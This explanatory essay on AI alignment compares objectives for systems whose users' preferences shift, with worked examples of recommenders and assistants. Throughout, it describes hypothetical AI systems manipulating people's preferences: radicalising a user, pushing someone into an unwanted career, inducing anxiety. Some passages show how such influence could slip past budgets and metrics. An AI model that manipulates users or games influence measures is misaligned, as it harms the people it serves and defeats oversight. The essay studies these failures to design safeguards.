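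Bob's AI has the option of doing nothing, but a social media feed has to show something. Researchers have compared feeds with a newest-first list, a different recommender, randomly chosen items and no platform at all. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. In their 2022 recommender study, they used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. But random items also changed their simulated users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the recommenders that optimized for engagement.

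The baseline is even harder to define for a system already in use. Its users' current preferences are partly a result of using it, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have wanted. Switching it off would change them too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a randomized experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook followed less news, became less politically polarized and reported higher well-being. A designer could therefore find that a feed has a large influence on people when the baseline is life without Facebook, but almost no influence when the baseline is ordinary use.

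### Judging by the preferences people would have had

The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point if the AI had done nothing:

U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | the AI does nothing) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If the person could have developed in several ways, the objective weights each possible self's score by its probability. The AI can't change these probabilities, so it gains nothing directly by changing the person.

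If the AI did nothing, ordinary Bob would stay ordinary, so the AI leaves him alone. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would become ordinary after one step of inaction, so his conspiracist preferences count only for the first of the ten steps. The AI's best plan is then to show him one video and stop, which scores 100 + 9 × 10 = 190, whereas under initial evaluation it would keep showing him videos at every step.

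The objective works badly when people would have changed for the worse anyway. Suppose Bob's friends are sending him conspiracy videos, and there is a probability p that he would be a conspiracy theorist at a given step without the AI. Showing him a video scores 100p − 100(1 − p), and doing nothing scores 10(1 − p) − 100p. The video scores higher if p is above 11/31, or about 35 percent. At 40 percent, the AI would show him a video too, even though he would probably have resisted his friends' influence.

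Derek, the would-be poet, does no better. He would still want to be a poet if the AI did nothing, so the AI pushes him into a life he hates.

Designers can also use the comparison to decide whether a system needs investigating before release. In the 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues scored a recommender's choices in two ways, by the tastes users had at the time and by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. A much higher score on the first measure would be a reason to investigate. In their evaluation, the recommender that planned ahead scored 35 percent worse than the one that optimized only the next step, which in turn scored 40 percent worse than a recommender penalized for manipulating users' preferences. They concede that this test will also penalize some harmless systems, since no list of safe changes is likely to be complete.

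### Ignoring effects that work through preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a related method, an objective that counts an action's effects on the AI's reward only when they don't pass through anything "delicate." Part of the world is delicate if it is hard to say what one wants it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

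In the paper's simplest example, an AI has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but someone is blocking it, and the AI could push them into the river. An ordinary reward maximizer pushes them. Under the path-specific objective, the person's position is delicate, so the AI has to score the short way as if they were still standing there. The short way then earns nothing, so the AI goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the AI takes the short way.

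To use this method with people, designers need to forecast how those people's preferences would develop by default. They can simulate a policy they trust, assume a rule for how preferences drift, or hold preferences fixed as they are now. Farquhar and colleagues point out that current-RF optimization uses a fixed state in the same way.

For ordinary Bob, the method removes the gain from converting him, because the AI has to score later videos as ordinary Bob would. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and the AI replans at every step, it takes his present state as given, as it does when someone has fallen into the river, and shows him the video he now wants. That video keeps him a conspiracy theorist, so the AI does the same at the next step. The result is lock-in, even though the AI gains nothing from keeping him that way.

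Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate thing is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and increased training time by less than 15 percent. But tastes still drifted, partly because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

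They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they also describe how this could fail. The content that most interests someone, given their current view of the world, might radicalize them.

### Forbidding any influence

A stricter objective also rules out side effects. Carroll and colleagues consider an AI that picks the policy with the highest real-time score among those that let the person's preferences evolve exactly as they naturally would. This AI leaves both Bob and Derek alone.

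Such an AI could not teach or give therapy. Music lessons can give someone a lasting love of playing, and therapy can lead a client to reject a harmful habit of thought. Both change what the person would otherwise have wanted, so the constraint forbids them even if the person asked for them.

Taken literally, an objective to avoid shaping preferences could even forbid a weather forecast, since someone who learns that it will rain may rate an umbrella more highly. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in someone's reward function, but to apply this distinction, designers would have to tell the two kinds of change apart.

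### Choosing one set of preferences

Designers could instead pick one set of preferences as the right one and score everything by it. They might choose the preferences a person would have with more knowledge and clearer thinking, but someone still has to decide what those are, and Bob's case depends entirely on that decision. Even a sensible choice can backfire, as it does for Derek, because pursuing the chosen preferences can move people's actual preferences away from them.

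### Acting only when every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that allows some influence without choosing a judge. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the total score that self θ would expect to give policy π. The AI chooses a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others.

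In their example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could encourage either. These numbers fit their description:

| | Do nothing | Encourage cooking | Encourage teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undecided Taylor** | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Taylor the cook** | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| **Taylor the teacher** | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Every self prefers either career to staying stuck, so the rule allows the AI to help. It can't determine which career the AI should encourage, because the cook and the teacher disagree about which is better. Each self compares the options only by its own ratings, so the rule doesn't require putting different selves' ratings on a common scale.

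The rule permits nothing in Bob's case, because his ordinary self objects to even one video. Diana's trainer can't act either, because Diana objects to every nudge when she is tired.

The rule resembles a test from the debate about nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. As Carroll and colleagues explain, Pettigrew objected that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating the person's preferences. He suggested requiring that people approve of the nudge both before and after it happens.

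Carroll and colleagues' rule goes further by giving a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose the AI could also turn Taylor into a hermit who despised both careers. The hermit's objection would stop the AI from helping, even if the AI would never create the hermit. A more powerful AI can create more selves, so it would face more vetoes.

Unanimity can also permit troubling influence. Charlie's AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he drinks two units of water a day instead of one. Carroll and colleagues list this as the best policy under their rule, and mark it as hard to assess. Every version of Charlie thinks two units are better than one, and his anxiety doesn't affect the comparison because anxious Charlie would worry whichever amount he drank. Letting each self rate changes in its own preferences could solve this, but would also give each self another reason to veto a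 policy.

### The same two cases under eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each one does if the AI plans ten steps ahead, except for the objective that covers only the next step.

| Objective | Ordinary Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time** | Shows him the videos | Leaves him alone |
| **Final** | Shows him the videos | Pushes him into poetry |
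| **Initial** | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| **Next step only** | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| **Natural shifts** | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| **No influence** | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| **One chosen self** | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| **Unanimity** | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

They conclude that each objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The two that reliably avoid influencing either man's preferences would also stop an AI from doing much good.

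This argument relies on counterexamples, so it doesn't rule out a better objective. Carroll and colleagues suspect that when preferences change, there may be no definitive answer about what is best. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Governing change instead of preventing it

Kanwal and Tran also think the unanimity rule would recommend inaction too often. They say inaction always passes because it leaves preferences unchanged. That isn't quite right, since people's preferences also change when an AI does nothing. Inaction passes because the rule compares it with itself. But their complaint about excessive caution still holds.

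In their view, AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence. Their AI forms its best estimate of a person's well-being from the person's behaviour, feedback and language, and may maximize that estimate only within five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Inner coherence** | Conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values stays within a limit |
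| **Reflective endorsement** | By their final preferences, the person is not too dissatisfied with what happened |
| **Bounded influence** | The person's preferences stay close to a baseline at every step, and the gaps add up to no more than a fixed budget |
| **Epistemic integrity** | Factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences do not grow, on average |
| **Empowerment under uncertainty** | The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

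Reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences to assess a plan, as final evaluation does. But it sets a condition for the plan to meet rather than a score to maximize, so the AI has no reason to make the final self more enthusiastic than necessary. The condition is useful in Derek's case because he ends up hating the life of a poet, so the plan would fail it.

By itself, the constraint can still reward an AI for changing the person who judges it. Suppose the AI relies on Bob's later ratings and wrongly estimates that the videos are good for him. A plan to show him one video and then stop fails the constraint, because he ends up as his ordinary self and regrets watching it. But a plan to show him videos at every step passes, because he ends up approving of them all.

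The other constraints would probably protect Bob. If ordinary Bob is at 0 on a scale of preferences and conspiracist Bob is at 1, showing him videos for ten steps puts him 1 away from the do-nothing baseline at each step, for a total of 10. Any budget below 10 rules this out. Showing him videos only near the end would use less of the budget, but a newly converted Bob would regret the earlier steps without them. Epistemic integrity also protects him if the conspiracy theories are false, and most readers probably side with ordinary Bob because they assume the theories are false.

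Paul, the artist who might become a banker, is harder to protect. Suppose an AI wrongly estimates that banking is best for him and steers him into it for ten years. If he still has an artist's values at the end, he will reject those years. But if the AI gives him a banker's values in the final year, he will endorse all ten, even though his preferences differed from the baseline for only one. If a full change of values counts as 1 per year, this uses 1 unit of the budget, while changing him at the start would use 10.

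The AI could change what Paul wants without telling him anything false, for example by praising his work at the bank and introducing him to bankers he likes. Inner coherence might not prevent this either, because Paul would have less inner conflict if he were fully converted than if he were half-converted. Empowerment matters most while the AI is unsure what Paul wants, and he may seem very sure once he has changed.

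A limit on how far Paul may be from the baseline at any one time would help more. Kanwal and Tran describe this as a limit on the speed of change, although their formula limits the distance. But the formula compares only average preferences across possible outcomes. If an AI were equally likely to turn a moderate into a left-wing or right-wing radical, the average would stay in the middle and the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the full probability distributions, as Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence does, would reveal the change.

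Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. If Paul had to approve throughout the last five years, the AI would need to change his values earlier and use 5 units of the budget, so a budget of 3 would prevent the change. The constraints can reinforce each other, but only if designers choose suitable limits. Kanwal and Tran don't specify those limits or how to measure preferences and the baseline.

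They do allow different baselines for different uses. The baseline for an AI tutor, for instance, could be a human tutor's effects, which would allow for teaching. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Someone then has to decide which changes would be improvements.

Per-person limits could also miss changes across a whole population, the level that Tomašev and colleagues model. If an assistant moved a million users slightly in the same direction, the change in each user might stay within the budget. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less varied.

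Keswani and colleagues suggest different remedies for different causes of change. If someone has changed their mind for good reasons, developers could give their newer answers more weight. If the answers vary at random, developers could use training methods that tolerate noise. And if someone has stopped considering some of the relevant facts, developers may be right to ignore the change. This approach could treat Bob and Diana differently if developers knew why each had changed.

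### Replacing preferences as the target

Some critics think that AI shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject what they call the preferentist approach. This approach assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as much as possible, and that AI systems should align with the preferences of one or more people.

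Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not follow expected utility theory, the standard account of how to maximize preference satisfaction under uncertainty. The theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on these standards.

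Such standards could distinguish cases that receive the same ratings. A news service's standards might forbid misleading Bob, even if he would be pleased afterwards. A personal trainer's might permit nudging Diana if she had signed up for it, and a tutor's might permit changing a pupil's tastes through honest teaching.

An AI that follows role-based standards could still be an optimizer. Carroll and colleagues prove that any way of scoring a whole course of events can be turned into an ordinary, unchanging reward function by including the full history in the state of the world and giving the entire reward at the end. So the disagreement with preferentists is more about what justifies the score than about whether an AI maximizes one.

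A standard for assistants must also specify whether to follow Alice's earlier request to refuse her unhealthy food or her later request to order it. It might let Alice decide, when she makes the first request, how difficult it should be to cancel. But the people who negotiate the standard will change their minds too, perhaps under the influence of AI systems, so they also need to agree on how to revise it.
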